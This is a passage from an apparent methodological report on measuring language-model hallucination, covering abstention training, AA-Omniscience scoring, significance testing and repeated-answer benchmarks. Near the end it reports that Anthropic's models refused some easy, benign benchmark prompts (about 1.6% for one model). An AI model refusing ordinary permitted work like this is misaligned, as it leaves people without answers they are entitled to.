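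The consistency check gives a rough estimate of how many errors this objection applies to. For Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, about two thirds of the wrong answers disappeared when the model had to give the same answer twice. Those errors look like guesses, and comparing the two answers exposed them even if the models' stated confidence would not have. In the remaining third, the model gave the same wrong answer both times. For Claude Opus 4.5 the proportions were reversed, perhaps because it had already abstained where it was least sure. Better scoring could plausibly reduce the guesses, but not the errors that a model repeats.

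Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how sure a model should be before it answers. A test that states its penalty for errors therefore measures whether a model can adjust its caution, while a test that hides its scoring rule is closer to ordinary use. Scoring each response only as right, wrong or no answer is also crude, because it treats "I would guess 1951" like a flat assertion, and a wrong birthday like a false claim that someone was convicted of murder.

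More knowledge or web search would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. OpenAI points out that a model cannot find the answers to some questions, such as the birthday of someone who has never published it. It adds that a small model may recognize its limits more easily. For example, a model that has no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that has a little must estimate whether that is enough to answer.

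### Training models to abstain

Developers can also train a model to abstain without waiting for the popular tests to change. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used a reward of one if everything in a model's reply was correct and zero otherwise. "I don't know" contains no false statement, so it presumably earned the reward too, whereas the all-or-nothing scoring that encourages guessing gives it no credit. The models learned to abstain when they lacked the knowledge, and gave 44.4% fewer wrong short answers in one comparison and 21.7% fewer in another.

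Terven and colleagues compared two ways of improving Qwen3-14B's abstentions, using thresholds of 65% and 85%. One was to train the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. The other was to train a separate selector to decide which of the model's answers to release, leaving the model unchanged.

Their starting point was a simple filter. It showed the model its own answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and turned the model's scores for "True" and "False" into a probability:

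confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(αz + β))

Here *z* is the score for "True" minus the score for "False". Without calibration, α is 1 and β is 0. To calibrate, the researchers fitted both to 500 separate questions with known answers. The fit kept the answers in the same order of confidence but corrected the overconfidence. On trivia questions, average coverage over the two thresholds fell from 71% to 20%, and the error rate on answered questions fell from 36% to 23%.

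The selector learned from 8,000 of the model's own answers, marked right or wrong. It raised coverage from 20% to 31% and cut the error rate on the questions answered from 23% to 14.5%. This is an improvement in judgement, because greater caution alone would have lowered coverage.

The reinforcement learning results were inconclusive. The researchers ran each of four versions of the training three times, and the differences between versions varied too much from run to run to show that any of the changes helped. One possible reason is that the model learns from how each of its eight responses to a question scores relative to the others. If all eight are answers rather than abstentions, raising the threshold lowers every score by the same amount, so the model learns nothing from the higher threshold about when to abstain.

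The selector also transferred poorly to NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. It did better than the simple filter, but its average score was still below zero, so always abstaining would have scored higher. Strict grading accounted for part of the low score. A reviewer checked 150 responses from both question sets and judged that 40 of those the automatic grader had marked wrong were right. Correcting these grades moved the selector's score on NQ-Open closer to zero but not above it.

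## AA-Omniscience and the models of 2026

AA-Omniscience is a closed-book test of general knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its questions come from fields such as law, health and software engineering, and few resemble the biographical questions in the earlier tests. It matters here because it is large, includes the newest models and is the source of many of the hallucination rates that journalists quote. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a widely read yearly survey of the field, has a section on it. The company calculates its hallucination rate differently from OpenAI or Bang and colleagues, so a model can have a rate of 86% while getting only 37% of the questions wrong.

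### Questions and grading

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or discarded the ambiguous ones. To make sure the questions were hard enough, the researchers also tried them on models from many companies. Each question has a short answer, such as a name, date or number. Two examples are the heating value of coal coke and the name of the 2020 Privy Council case on remoteness of damage in contract law.

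The instructions tell the model to admit when it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Unlike the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, they don't state how heavily a wrong answer is penalized.

Another language model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. A partially correct answer is accurate but has the wrong level of detail, such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8.

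AA-Omniscience grades hedged answers more leniently than SimpleQA, which counts any false statement as an error. In one example from the grading instructions, a model says it doesn't know who first proposed a well-known philosophical thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The right answer is Ginet, and the response counts as not attempted. A model that gave the same disclaimer but named only Goldman would presumably avoid a penalty too.

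The instructions are also inconsistent about numbers. An answer of "100.2 million" counts as correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but "28.1 million" counts as partially correct when the reference is 28 million. In a biographical example, a height of 1.75 m counts as correct for someone who is 1.73 m tall.

The main score is the net score multiplied by 100, and partially correct answers count as zero, like abstentions. In the first results, from November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the leader, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 4.8. A program that always abstained would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a later version could halve the penalty for wrong answers.

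### How the hallucination rate works

Artificial Analysis divides the wrong answers by all the responses that were not correct:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

Model A, from the invented example at the start, got 40 questions right, got 10 wrong, and abstained on 50, so its rate is 10/60, or 17%. Model B got 70 right, got 20 wrong, and abstained on 10, so its rate is 20/30, or 67%. B's rate by this formula is four times A's, although its overall error rate is only twice as high and its error rate when answering is almost the same.

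The formula is meant to show how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. That is worth knowing, but it is a poor guide to how many errors a user will meet:

| Correct | Wrong | No answer | Artificial Analysis rate | Error rate when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 1% |
| 2 | 1 | 97 | 1% | 33% |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | undefined |

The model in the top row is nearly perfect but has the worst possible rate, because its only miss was a wrong answer rather than an abstention. The program in the bottom row always abstains, which gives it the best possible rate.

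Learning more can also raise a model's rate. Suppose model A learns the answers to 30 of the 50 questions it left unanswered. It now gets 70 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 20, so its rate doubles from 17% to 33% even though it makes no new errors. Conversely, a model can lower its rate by abstaining on questions it could answer correctly.

One advantage of the formula is that easy questions don't affect it. If a tester removes 50 questions that model B got right, B's overall error rate doubles to 40% and its error rate when answering rises from 22% to 50%, but its Artificial Analysis rate stays at 67%. This is useful for a company that regularly discards questions that have become too easy.

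### Converting a published rate

A reader who also knows the model's accuracy can recover the other measures. If *c* is the accuracy and *h* is the Artificial Analysis rate, then

overall error rate = h × (1 − c)

net score = c − h × (1 − c)

error rate when answering = h × (1 − c) / (c + h × (1 − c))

The last formula treats partially correct answers as unanswered, so it slightly overstates the error rate.

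GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026, had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. It therefore did not answer 43% of the questions correctly, and it gave wrong answers to 86% of those, or 37% of all questions. Subtracting 37 from 57 gives a net score of 20, the score Artificial Analysis published.

The same calculation works for other models that took the original version of the test:

| Model | Artificial Analysis rate | Accuracy | Overall error rate | Coverage | Error rate when answering |
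|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 16% | 22% | 38% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 49% | 36% | 31% | 67% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 64% | 65% | 22% | 87% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 39% | 39% | 78% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 73% | 67% | 24% | 91% | 26% |
| GPT-5 | 81% | 39% | 49% | 88% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 57% | 37% | 94% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91% | 54% | 42% | 96% | 44% |

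The rate for Claude Opus 4.1 is calculated from its accuracy and net score. The coverage figures leave out partially correct answers, so true coverage is a few points higher.

Fable 5 and Grok 4 have the same hallucination rate, but a quarter of Fable 5's answers were wrong, compared with half of Grok 4's. Claude Haiku 4.5 has the lowest hallucination rate in the table, but more than half of the answers it gives are wrong, the highest share in the table. Jackson and colleagues put Haiku among the models with "higher reliability", which is fair only in the sense that it often declines to answer when it lacks the answer.

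OpenAI's PersonQA results can also be converted to the Artificial Analysis formula. OpenAI gave o3 a hallucination rate of 33% on PersonQA, where it got 59% of the questions right. Dividing that 33% by the 41% of questions it didn't get right gives a rate of 80% under the Artificial Analysis formula. Most of the gap between o3's 33% and GPT-5.5's 86% therefore comes from the formula, and isn't evidence that OpenAI's models became far worse. The two tests also have different questions, so even the converted rates can't show which model is more accurate.

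### More right answers and more wrong ones

In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 72.6% for Fable 5.1, up from 63.6% for Fable 5. But the overall error rate rose only from 22.0% to 23.8%. Accuracy also rose by 1.8 points, from 65.4% to 67.2%, so the net score did not change. Even if Fable 5.1 had made no more errors than Fable 5, its hallucination rate would have risen to 67.1% because it got more questions right.

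Mythos 5.1 changed in a similar way in Anthropic's own closed-book tests. Its net score was slightly lower than Mythos 5's, so its extra answers were wrong slightly more often than right. Mythos 5.1 would have the higher hallucination rate by the Artificial Analysis formula, because it gave more wrong answers out of fewer responses that were not correct. Anthropic's system card lists correct, wrong and unsure responses separately, which is more useful than any single rate because readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

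A model can have a higher hallucination rate and still get a better net score. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on the index, while its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%. The new model guessed more often when it was unsure, but its right answers must have increased by more than its wrong ones.

Anthropic's safeguards also complicate the Fable models' results, because they pass some requests to a weaker model. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Opus 4.8 had answered 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions in Fable 5's test. Including those answers is reasonable, since customers would get them too, but it means the score does not measure Fable 5 alone. If the safeguards had refused these questions instead, and Opus 4.8's answers were about as accurate as the rest, Fable 5's hallucination rate would have been about 49% instead of 64%,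 and its accuracy would have been about six points lower.

### Version 1.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon

Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience in October 2026. The new version has 3,000 questions on the same 42 topics, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company dropped the 600 questions it had made public and those that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. It warns that scores are not directly comparable with those from the original version.

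Part of the new set is public too. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page with the current results, reports an average difference of 0.2 points between 86 models' scores on the public and private questions. Outsiders can therefore run a fair approximation of the test, which they can't do with PersonQA.

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. The best net score a year earlier was 4.8. The newer version of the benchmark removed easy questions, which lowered most models' scores, so comparing the two net scores probably understates the improvement. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which launched in October for selected users only, has the lowest hallucination rate, 4.2% (Voss, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*).

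| Model | Artificial Analysis rate | Accuracy | Overall error rate | Coverage | Error rate when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum reasoning | about 57% | 79% | 12% | 91% | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium reasoning | 4.2% | 45% to 66% | 1% to 2% | 47% to 67% | 2% to 5% |

Fable 5.2's hallucination rate is calculated from its rounded accuracy and net score, so it could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. Carbon's accuracy is estimated to be between 45% and about 66%. The lower limit comes from Voss, who writes that Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate among models that got at least 45% of the questions right. The upper limit comes from the three highest net scores, which all belong to versions of Fable 5.2. The lowest of these is 64, and Carbon would have beaten it with an accuracy above about 66%. The table also assumes that Voss's 4.2% hallucination rate for Carbon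 is for medium reasoning, because Artificial Analysis lists a rate of 4% for that setting.

Carbon is clearly more cautious than Fable 5.2, and its answers are more reliable. Fable 5.2's hallucination rate is nearly 14 times Carbon's (57% against 4.2%), but its error rate on the questions it answers is only about three to six times as high. Per 100 questions, Carbon gives about 10 fewer wrong answers and between 13 and 34 fewer right ones. It becomes the better choice once a wrong answer does between 1.2 and 3.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Many people would put the harm of a false statement about a private citizen well above that range.

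The ranking also depends on how Artificial Analysis combines the scores. In its Intelligence Index, an overall ranking built from nine tests, AA-Omniscience is worth up to 15 points out of 100. Ten of these are for accuracy and five for a low hallucination rate. Fable 5.2 earns about 10 of the 15. Carbon, despite its lower net score, would earn more if its accuracy were 53% or higher. A program that always abstained would earn five.

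A lower hallucination rate can therefore raise a model's overall rank. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) lists lower hallucination as one reason Argon, Google's model before Carbon, caught up with the leaders. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) lists AA-Omniscience among the four tests on which Carbon ranked first at launch.

The hallucination rate is calculated only from the questions a model does not answer correctly, so it is based on fewer questions as models improve. For Fable 5.2, that was about 630 of the 3,000 questions. The margin of error for its hallucination rate is therefore about four points either way, compared with about 1.5 points for its accuracy.

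### Quoted rates without the accuracy

Reports on Carbon's launch seem to contradict each other. Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, called it the model least likely to hallucinate. Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, reported that it had a higher hallucination rate than Argon. Both may be right, because a model's rate can change with its reasoning setting. In the current results, Carbon with medium reasoning is just ahead of Argon with high reasoning, and Carbon with high reasoning could well be behind both.

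A more serious mistake is to treat the rate as a share of all questions. Voss writes that a version of Grok, the best of 25 models in Stanford's report, hallucinated on roughly 22% of the questions. If that figure is the Artificial Analysis rate, which the report drew on, the share of all questions must be lower. It would be 11% for a model that got half of them right. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* avoids this mistake by explaining that the model's 91% rate applies to questions it can't answer, but readers still need the model's accuracy, 54%, to work out that it got 42% of all the questions wrong.

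Very low rates need the most careful interpretation. LFM3-1.7B, with only 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate on version 1.1, at 8%. In an earlier list from Artificial Analysis, the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. Models of this size store few facts, so they probably got these rates by leaving most questions unanswered. Another list from Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 4.1 a rate of 0%. The same model's launch results imply a rate of about 49%, so the 0% is more likely due to missing data than a perfect record.

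A hallucination rate from AA-Omniscience is weak evidence about biographical questions, even when accuracy is reported with it. In the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 led in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health, so a model's rank changed between the test's own domains. GPT-5 had a higher hallucination rate than Grok 4 (81% against 64%), but it made no errors in its biography of Monperrus, while Grok 4 made nine.

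## How many questions it takes to tell two models apart

Two models can get different scores on a test by luck, because another set of questions might have suited the lower-scoring model better. AA-Omniscience reduces the effect of luck by asking thousands of questions, but many comparisons use only 20 or 50. The number of questions a tester needs depends mainly on how large the true gap between the models is and whether both answer the same questions.

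### Questions that only one model gets wrong

Suppose models X and Y answer the same 100 questions about people, with no abstentions:

| | Y right | Y wrong |
|---|---|---|
| X right | 80 | 9 |
| X wrong | 3 | 8 |

X has an error rate of 11% and Y has 17%. The 80 questions that both got right and the eight that both got wrong give no evidence about which model is better. That leaves 12 questions on which exactly one model erred. If the models are equally reliable, each of those errors is as likely to be X's as Y's.

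McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed. Let *b* be the smaller of the two counts, *c* the larger and *m* their sum. The exact version of the test gives

p = 2 × [C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, b)] / 2^m

where C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *m*. The sum is doubled because either model could have come out ahead. For a split of 3 to 9, *p* is 15%, well above the conventional cut-off of 5%, so the six-point gap between X and Y could easily be luck.

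If X makes no errors, *b* is zero and the formula becomes 2/2^c, which gives 6.3% for five errors by Y and 3.1% for six. The difference is therefore significant only if Y makes at least six errors on the same questions. The length of the test doesn't enter the formula, so six errors are enough whether the test has 20 questions or 2,000, but a test with five questions can never show a significant difference between two models.

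The threshold rises if the better model makes errors of its own:

| Errors only X makes | Errors only Y must make |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 23 |

For an 80% chance of making at least six errors, Y needs a true error rate of about 37% on 20 questions, 15% on 50 and 8% on 100. If Y's true rate is 10%, it will make about two errors in 20 questions, and a tester who sees scores of 20 and 18 out of 20 has learned almost nothing about which model is better.

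### Sample sizes for two error rates

A tester can also work out in advance how many questions to ask. The simplest case is one in which each model answers its own random set of *n* questions. If the true error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard error of the difference between the observed rates is √(V/n), where

V = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)

An observed gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A true gap of exactly that size would pass only half the time, because luck shrinks the observed gap as often as it widens it. To pass in 80% of tests, the true gap δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors wide, or 2.80 in total. Statisticians call that 80% the power of the test. Solving δ = 2.80 × √(V/n) for *n* gives

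n = 7.85 × V / δ²

| True error rates | Questions per model |
|---|---|
| 16% and 33% | 97 |
| 16% and 19% | about 2,500 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |

The first row is the gap OpenAI reported between o1 and o3 on PersonQA. A tester would have about an even chance of detecting it with 50 questions per model, and roughly a one in four chance with 20. The second row is the gap between o1 and GPT-4.5. If PersonQA had about 500 questions, a true gap of that size would have come out statistically significant only about a quarter of the time, unless OpenAI compared the two models question by question.

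In each of the last two rows, one model makes twice as many errors as the other, but the comparison in the last row takes more than five times as many questions. Short tests therefore become less useful for telling models apart as the models improve, even if the ratio of their error rates stays the same.

In a similar example, Miller concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions to detect a three-point gap. He assumes there that answers to the same question don't vary. With the variation he assumes in another example, and one answer per question, his formula gives nearly 3,900 questions.

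### How much pairing saves

Asking both models the same questions, which statisticians call pairing, usually reduces the number required, since an unusually hard set then lowers both scores. Let *b* and *c* now stand for the shares of all questions that only the first model and only the second model get wrong. The formula becomes

n = 7.85 × (b + c − δ²) / δ²

If the models' errors are unrelated, this gives the same number as before. The more errors they share, the smaller *b* and *c* become. In the most favourable case, the weaker model gets wrong everything the better one does, plus some more. The better model then makes no errors that the weaker one avoids, so the rule of six applies. The last column below gives the number of questions needed for an 80% chance that the weaker model makes six extra errors.

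| True error rates | Separate questions | Same questions, typical overlap | Same questions, full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% and 33% | 97 | about 50 | about 45 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 | about 215 | about 160 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 | about 1,150 | about 790 |

The "typical" column uses a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on published tests. When both models answer the same questions, the standard error of the gap between their scores is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score. If they answered separate questions, it would be about 1.4 times as large. Using the same questions therefore roughly halves the variance and the number of questions needed.

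For HumanEval, a fixed set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that the gap between two models that each solve about half of the problems must reach 11 points to be significant without pairing and 8 points with it. These thresholds apply to the observed gap, so the true gap would have to be larger for an 80% chance of detection. The rule comes from tests of correctness such as mathematics and code. Models trained on much the same web pages about people probably share many errors too, but the overlap on biographical questions could be smaller or larger than on those tests.

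Pairing requires the results for each question. Readers can't tell from published totals of 11% and 17% whether the split was 3 to 9 or 0 to 6, and the second would be significant. If a developer publishes question-by-question results, anyone can run the stronger test without collecting more data.

All these numbers are minimums, because they assume independent questions and accurate marking. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing, which found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. A gap that looks like three standard errors would then be between 1.2 and 1.8, which is not significant. *A Calibrated Instrument* includes a simple safeguard: comparing two sets of answers from the same model as if they came from different models. If the method often finds a difference there, its error bars are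 too narrow.

### Ranking many models

The 33 models in Monperrus's table make 33 × 32 / 2 = 528 pairs. If all the models had the same true error rate and a tester compared every pair at the 5% significance level, up to about 26 pairs would appear to differ by chance.

The strict remedy is the Bonferroni correction, the same one used for picking out error-free models. For 528 pairs, it lowers the cut-off from 5% to 0.0095%. Fourteen errors against none give a *p* of 0.0122%, which is just too high, and fifteen give 0.0061%. A model must therefore get at least fifteen questions wrong, instead of six, to be told apart from an error-free one. In a 50-question test, that is 30% of the questions.

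Planning for the correction requires almost three times as many questions. To separate error rates of 16% and 33% with 80% power, the tester needs about 280 questions per model instead of 97. To separate rates of 5% and 10%, the tester needs about 1,240 instead of 430.

Testers can use a lower threshold if they decide which models to compare before the test. Comparing one new model with 32 older ones takes 32 comparisons, and the threshold is then eleven errors against none. For a single pair chosen before the test, it stays at six. A tester who looks at the results before picking the best and worst models has in effect made all 528 comparisons, and should use the threshold of fifteen.

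Another option is to test first whether the models differ at all. Cochran's Q test extends McNemar's to more than two models and gives one *p* value for the whole table. It can show that some models are better than others from fewer observed errors than a full ranking requires, but it doesn't identify which models are better.

Published rankings rarely pass such checks in full. *evalci* re-analysed a public comparison of many models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correction. According to its documentation, a two-point gap on a few thousand questions is often too small to distinguish from chance variation. Sorting models into a few broad groups would represent such results more accurately than giving each model its own rank.

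### Models that abstain at different rates

McNemar's test can mislead if it counts only errors, because an abstention then counts the same as a right answer. A program that always abstains would test as significantly better than any model that made six or more errors.

The invented models A and B from the start show how far this can go. Suppose their answers to the 100 questions overlapped like this:

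| | B right | B wrong | B abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 37 | 2 | 1 |
| A wrong | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| A abstains | 30 | 12 | 8 |

Only model A was wrong on 4 questions, and only model B was wrong on 14. McNemar's test gives a *p*-value of 0.03, so A makes significantly fewer errors.

To compare net scores, the tester subtracts A's score (1, 0 or −1) from B's on each question. The differences average 0.20, which matches the gap between B's net score of 50% and A's 30%. The standard error of this average is 0.078, the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of questions. B's 20-point lead therefore has a 95% interval of about 5 to 35 points, so it is also significant.

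The same 100 replies show that A is better on one test and B is better on the other, because A is more cautious and B knows more. Reporting only one of the tests would be misleading. The tester has to choose the penalty for a wrong answer before seeing the results.

The comparison between o1 and o3 has the same problem. About 97 questions per model are enough to detect the gap in overall error rates, but much of that gap comes from o3 answering more questions. Their net scores, 31% and 26%, are much closer, and each right answer adds a full point to a net score while each wrong one subtracts a point. By the formula for separate questions, detecting that five-percentage-point gap would take about 4,350 questions per model, so a test that shows one model answers more freely can easily be far too short to show which is more useful.

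The tester could also compare the models at equal coverage. A answered 50 questions, so the tester keeps B's 50 most confident answers and treats the other 40 as abstentions. If six of those 50 are wrong, B's error rate is 12%, compared with 20% for A at the same coverage. With so few answers, that gap could still be luck, and confirming it would take about 330 answers from each model. The method also needs a usable measure of confidence.

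Comparing the models only on questions that both answered is simpler but less fair. The table has 48 such questions, of which A got nine wrong and B eight. But A's abstentions largely determined which questions remained, so the comparison leaves out the 42 that B answered and A did not, including 30 that B got right. Telling both models to answer every question avoids that problem and measures knowledge well, but it gives no credit to a model for abstaining when it would have been wrong.

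### Different questions and repeated answers

A model's score varies for two reasons. Some questions are harder for it than others, so the score depends on which ones the tester happened to choose. The model may also answer the same question differently each time. If a tester asks *n* questions *K* times each, the variance of the average score is

(variance between questions + variance between answers / K) / n

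Repetition reduces only the second term. More questions reduce both.

In Miller's example, which compares two models on 198 questions, the smallest true gap detectable with 80% power is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 with ten. By the same formula, an unlimited number of answers would lower it only to 6.6 points. Asking about 610 questions once would detect the same gap as asking 198 questions ten times, with fewer than a third as many replies to mark. Repeating questions makes sense when good questions are scarce and replies are easy to collect and mark, which is often true of questions about people if the marking is automatic.

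Pairing helps most when the compared models find the same questions hard. Wang found that the variation between repeated answers to the same question was typically larger than the variation between questions in a paired comparison. On HumanEval, averaging repeated answers in a paired comparison lowered the smallest significant gap from 8 points to between 2 and 4. Factual answers also vary between attempts. For three of the four models Kalai and colleagues tested, about two thirds of the wrong answers did not recur on a second attempt.

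Lowering the temperature doesn't replace averaging over repeated answers. In Wang's results on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, variation between answers to the same question was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and variation between questions was larger at 0.2, but the total was the same. Miller explains why with a true-or-false test. If a model at normal temperature picks the right answer 60% of the time on one question and 40% of the time on another, then at zero it always gets the first right and the second wrong. Its answers to each question stop varying, but its scores differ more between questions, and repetition can't reduce that variation.

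An example from Wang shows why repeating the same questions can't replace adding new ones. One model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, and each gives the same answers every time. Repeating the test would reproduce the two-point gap. But a new set of 100 questions would typically move each score by about five points, so the gap is too small to show which model is better in general.

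The same is true of perfect scores. If a model answers 20 questions correctly 50 times each, the tester has 1,000 correct replies, but the upper limit on the share of other questions it would get wrong is still about 14%, the same as if each question had been asked once. Treating the replies as answers to 1,000 separate questions would wrongly put that limit at 0.3%.

Repeating each question shows more about how a model answers the questions in the test. If a model invents a thesis supervisor in one reply out of five, a single reply has an 80% chance of not containing the error, while ten replies have an 89% chance of containing it at least once. Repetition also distinguishes a false belief that the model states every time from a guess that changes between replies.

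### Easy questions asked six times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test from Google DeepMind, measures how reliably models answer easy questions. One prompt asks for the number of coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The 544 prompts form 136 families of four, each testing the same skill with small changes between prompts. Each of 18 models answered every prompt six times, without tools.

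For each prompt, the researchers calculated the chance that four answers drawn from the six would all be right. This chance is 1 if all six were right, 1/3 if five were, 1/15 if four were, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the chances for the four prompts in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are right, and the strictest score is the average over all families.

| Model | One answer right | At least one of four right | All four right | All 16 in a family right |
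|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Small differences on single answers become large when every answer has to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra in the first column and 29.4 points behind in the last. The gap grows partly because one wrong answer can make a whole family of 16 fail. On average, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong all six times and half from prompts that it got wrong only sometimes.

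Most of Astra's errors were consistent. If each answer had an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, Astra would have got all 16 answers right in only about 70% of families. It did so in 92.4% because its errors were concentrated in a few prompts. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the difference between 83.6% and 52.6% shows that a second attempt often changed the result.

Asking Astra each question six times showed which errors were consistent, but did almost nothing to make the estimate of its overall accuracy more precise. If its 3,264 answers had all been independent, its single-answer score would have a margin of error of about 0.5 points either way. The published margin is 1.5 points, slightly wider than the 1.2 points that 544 independent questions asked once would give.

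The margins also leave the order of neighbouring models unclear. In the last column, Astra's margin is 4.3 points and Sol's is 5.2, wide enough that their intervals overlap. A paired comparison might still separate the two models, because both answered the same prompts, but the researchers report only intervals for each model and no paired tests.

Refusals affected the ranking slightly. Kelly and colleagues count them as failures, and only Anthropic's models refused any prompts. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time, and its strictest score would rise from 63.0% to 67.4% if refusals and the few replies cut off for length counted as correct. Counting these and rare technical errors as correct for every model would only swap three pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking.

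These percentages are not error rates for questions about people. The researchers kept only prompts that had made at least one model fail during development, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. But the design would transfer well to questions about people. A tester could ask for the same person's birth year, supervisor and employer in several wordings, several times each, and report how often every answer was right.

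### Answers that change from day to day

In October 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from a project in which it had asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Fact-checkers marked by hand several chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

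Full Fact's project page, *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, defines consistency as giving materially the same answer over time and when the question is worded differently. Full Fact found clear failures of consistency "in a handful of cases", including a model that abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Answers to many of the questions were accurate, and no model repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive topics. More often, models presented outdated information as current, or rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

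The report gives good reason to distrust a test run on a single day, since a model marked wrong on Sunday might have been marked right on Monday. But 22 questions are too few to rank chatbots that differ only moderately, no matter how many weeks the test runs. Answers may also change over ten weeks for reasons other than chance, such as an update to the model or to a web page it consulted. Asking the same question several times in one day, and again on later days, would help separate chance from the effects of such updates.

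### When a short test is enough

A few questions are enough to tell two models apart when the gap between them is very large. In the tests by Ravichander and colleagues, GPT-4 described practically none of the impossible meetings between historical figures, while Alpaca 7B described 87%. With eight of those questions, Alpaca would have had a 93% chance of making at least six errors, enough for a significant difference from a model that made none. A tester choosing between a good model and a very bad one can therefore use a short test, provided they fix the number of questions in advance.

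A short test can also show that a model probably fails a fixed standard. If a developer promises an error rate of no more than 5%, four wrong answers in 20 are strong evidence against the promise, because a model with an error rate of exactly 5% would get four or more wrong only 1.6% of the time. Getting fewer than four wrong would be much weaker evidence that the promise is true.

If a company says that its model never invents facts about people, a single fabrication, such as a false murder conviction, disproves the claim without a statistical test. The tester should save the exact prompt, the reply and the model version, because the error may not occur again.

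Sometimes one success is equally informative. Wang points out that nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem, because it would be very unlikely to do so by guessing. The same reasoning applies, to a lesser degree, when a model correctly gives an obscure person's birthday. One right answer is good evidence that the model has learned that date, but not that it knows anyone else's.

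## Choosing questions that separate models

A tester who can't add more questions can try to choose ones on which the models get different results, since only those help to rank them. Practically every current model can name the country Nelson Mandela led, so asking about it doesn't help. Neither does a question about a village councillor if every model declines to answer it.

### Difficulty and discrimination

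Item response theory, a family of statistical methods used for exams such as the SAT, describes how much each question reveals about whoever answers it. In the two-parameter version, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The question's discrimination, *a*, is how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with ability. Testers look for the values that make earlier models' answers most probable. They can then keep *a* and *b* fixed and estimate a new model's ability from a few of its answers.

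Suppose a question asks who supervised the thesis of a little-known linguist, and its difficulty is 1. The chance of a right answer depends on its discrimination:

| Model's ability | Discrimination of 2 | Discrimination of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 38% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 62% |

With a discrimination of 2, the question usually separates a model of ability 0 from one of ability 2. With 0.5, the two models often get the same result.

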